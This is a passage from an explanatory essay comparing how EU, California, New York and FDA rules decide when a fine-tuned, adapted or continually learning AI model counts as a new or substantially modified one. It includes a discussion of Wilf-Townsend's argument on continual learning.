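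Providers can also use contracts to limit who makes variants. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests licence terms that restrict the kinds of fine-tuning a customer may do. Such terms could help a provider meet the third test, a closed set of variants. But they can conflict with another part of the AI Act, which exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must let anyone modify and redistribute the model freely, and so give up control over which variants exist, although the Commission accepts narrow, safety-oriented limits on use.

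### California leaves the line to developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. If a company trained a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and later used $2 \times 10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning, the total would be $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and the law would start to apply to the model. In Europe, the same extra training would not make the model a new one.

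Training an adapter is very unlikely to bring a customer under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, an amount of computing power above the law's threshold to train the model. This seems to exclude someone who adds a little training to another company's model.

SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report includes details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

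The act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The developer must follow this framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. It could choose a strict behavioural standard, such as a new report whenever refusal rates fall by 2 percentage points, or a lax standard based on compute. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports but need not write a framework, so they have less guidance on when an update counts as a substantial modification.

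This resembles the second test, a frozen variant, with a tolerance that the developer sets. The arrangement can adapt to new training methods faster than a statute could. It also lets the company that would have to do the extra work decide when it is necessary.

An older California law, AB 2013, uses a test that is closer to one based on behaviour. It requires developers to publish documentation about their training data before they release a generative AI system to the public, and again for each substantial modification. An update is substantial if it materially changes the system's functionality or performance, and the definition expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. An adapter like the furniture shop's could meet that definition even though training it took very little compute. But developers only have to describe the data, and a truthful description of 5,000 customer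 emails would not reveal that the adapter had started to discourage refunds.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models based on their origin as well as their compute. It included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A distilled model can have entirely new weights and still imitate its teacher, so a rule about copied or altered weights would not cover it. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

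### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators took up the same problem several years earlier. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm does not change with use and always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes as it learns, so it may later give a different result for the same input.

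"Locked" is essentially the second test, a frozen variant. It concerns what the whole product does, so an adapter would count as part of the algorithm. A product with an unchanged base and a nightly adapter would be adaptive. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random would fail the definition's first half even with frozen weights, because it can answer the same question in two ways.)

The FDA had typically authorised only locked algorithms, and a significant later change could require another review. In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

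Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on images from new makes of scanner, provided that each version finds at least 92% of the cases in a sealed test set and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients. Detecting broken ribs would be a new purpose outside the plan, so the company would need a new application. Plans can also allow different versions for different hospitals, which is similar to a provider's collection of customer adapters.

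This arrangement resembles the third test, a closed set of variants, except that the regulator approves a procedure for producing versions instead of inspecting each one. It also addresses the problem that test results stop applying when a model changes, because every update must pass the agreed checks before release. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

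The approach depends on the product having a narrow purpose. Doctors can agree on what a pneumonia detector should find, and a sealed set of X-rays can test reasonably well whether it does. A general chatbot has no such list of correct results, and training it on one subject can change its behavior on another that nobody thought to test. A furniture adapter falls in between. The provider could promise that each nightly version will pass a test on the 2,000 awkward emails and still miss a change in how the model handles medical questions. It could reduce that risk by blocking questions unrelated to furniture, which would make the product more like the X-ray software.

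### Laws written for finished models

Wilf-Townsend (2025), a Georgetown University law professor, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, published on Lawfare, that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product and would poorly fit models that keep learning. His first concern is compute thresholds like those in the AI Act and SB 53, because compute used before release becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do if it gains abilities in use. If each user's copy learns separately, there would be at least as many models as users. Audits before release would have the same weakness, because a university laboratory might gradually add dangerous abilities to a model that was safe when it arrived.

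In Wilf-Townsend's liability example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably could not have noticed or prevented it. The developer understands models best but no longer controls this one. Wilf-Townsend thinks such cases would also weaken proposals to regulate AI companies as organisations, since the important changes could happen after those companies' involvement ended.

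His argument about thresholds already applies to ordinary fine-tuning, which can change a model's behavior with almost no compute. It is less convincing against the EU's rules for original providers, who must keep assessing models with systemic risk after release. His point about losing control also depends on who holds the weights. A provider that hosts every adapter can still test and remove them, even if customers supply all the training data. The insurance agent's case is hardest to solve when the model runs on the agent's own computer.

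Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that continual learning may never arrive in general-purpose models, or may amount to little more than better memory. If it does arrive, he expects pressure for continuous monitoring, possibly of each user's copy, which could expose private conversations to inspectors. Regulators might instead control how developers allow their models to change. They could do this with an FDA-style plan, with the provider rather than the insurance agent responsible for showing that each update stayed within the plan.
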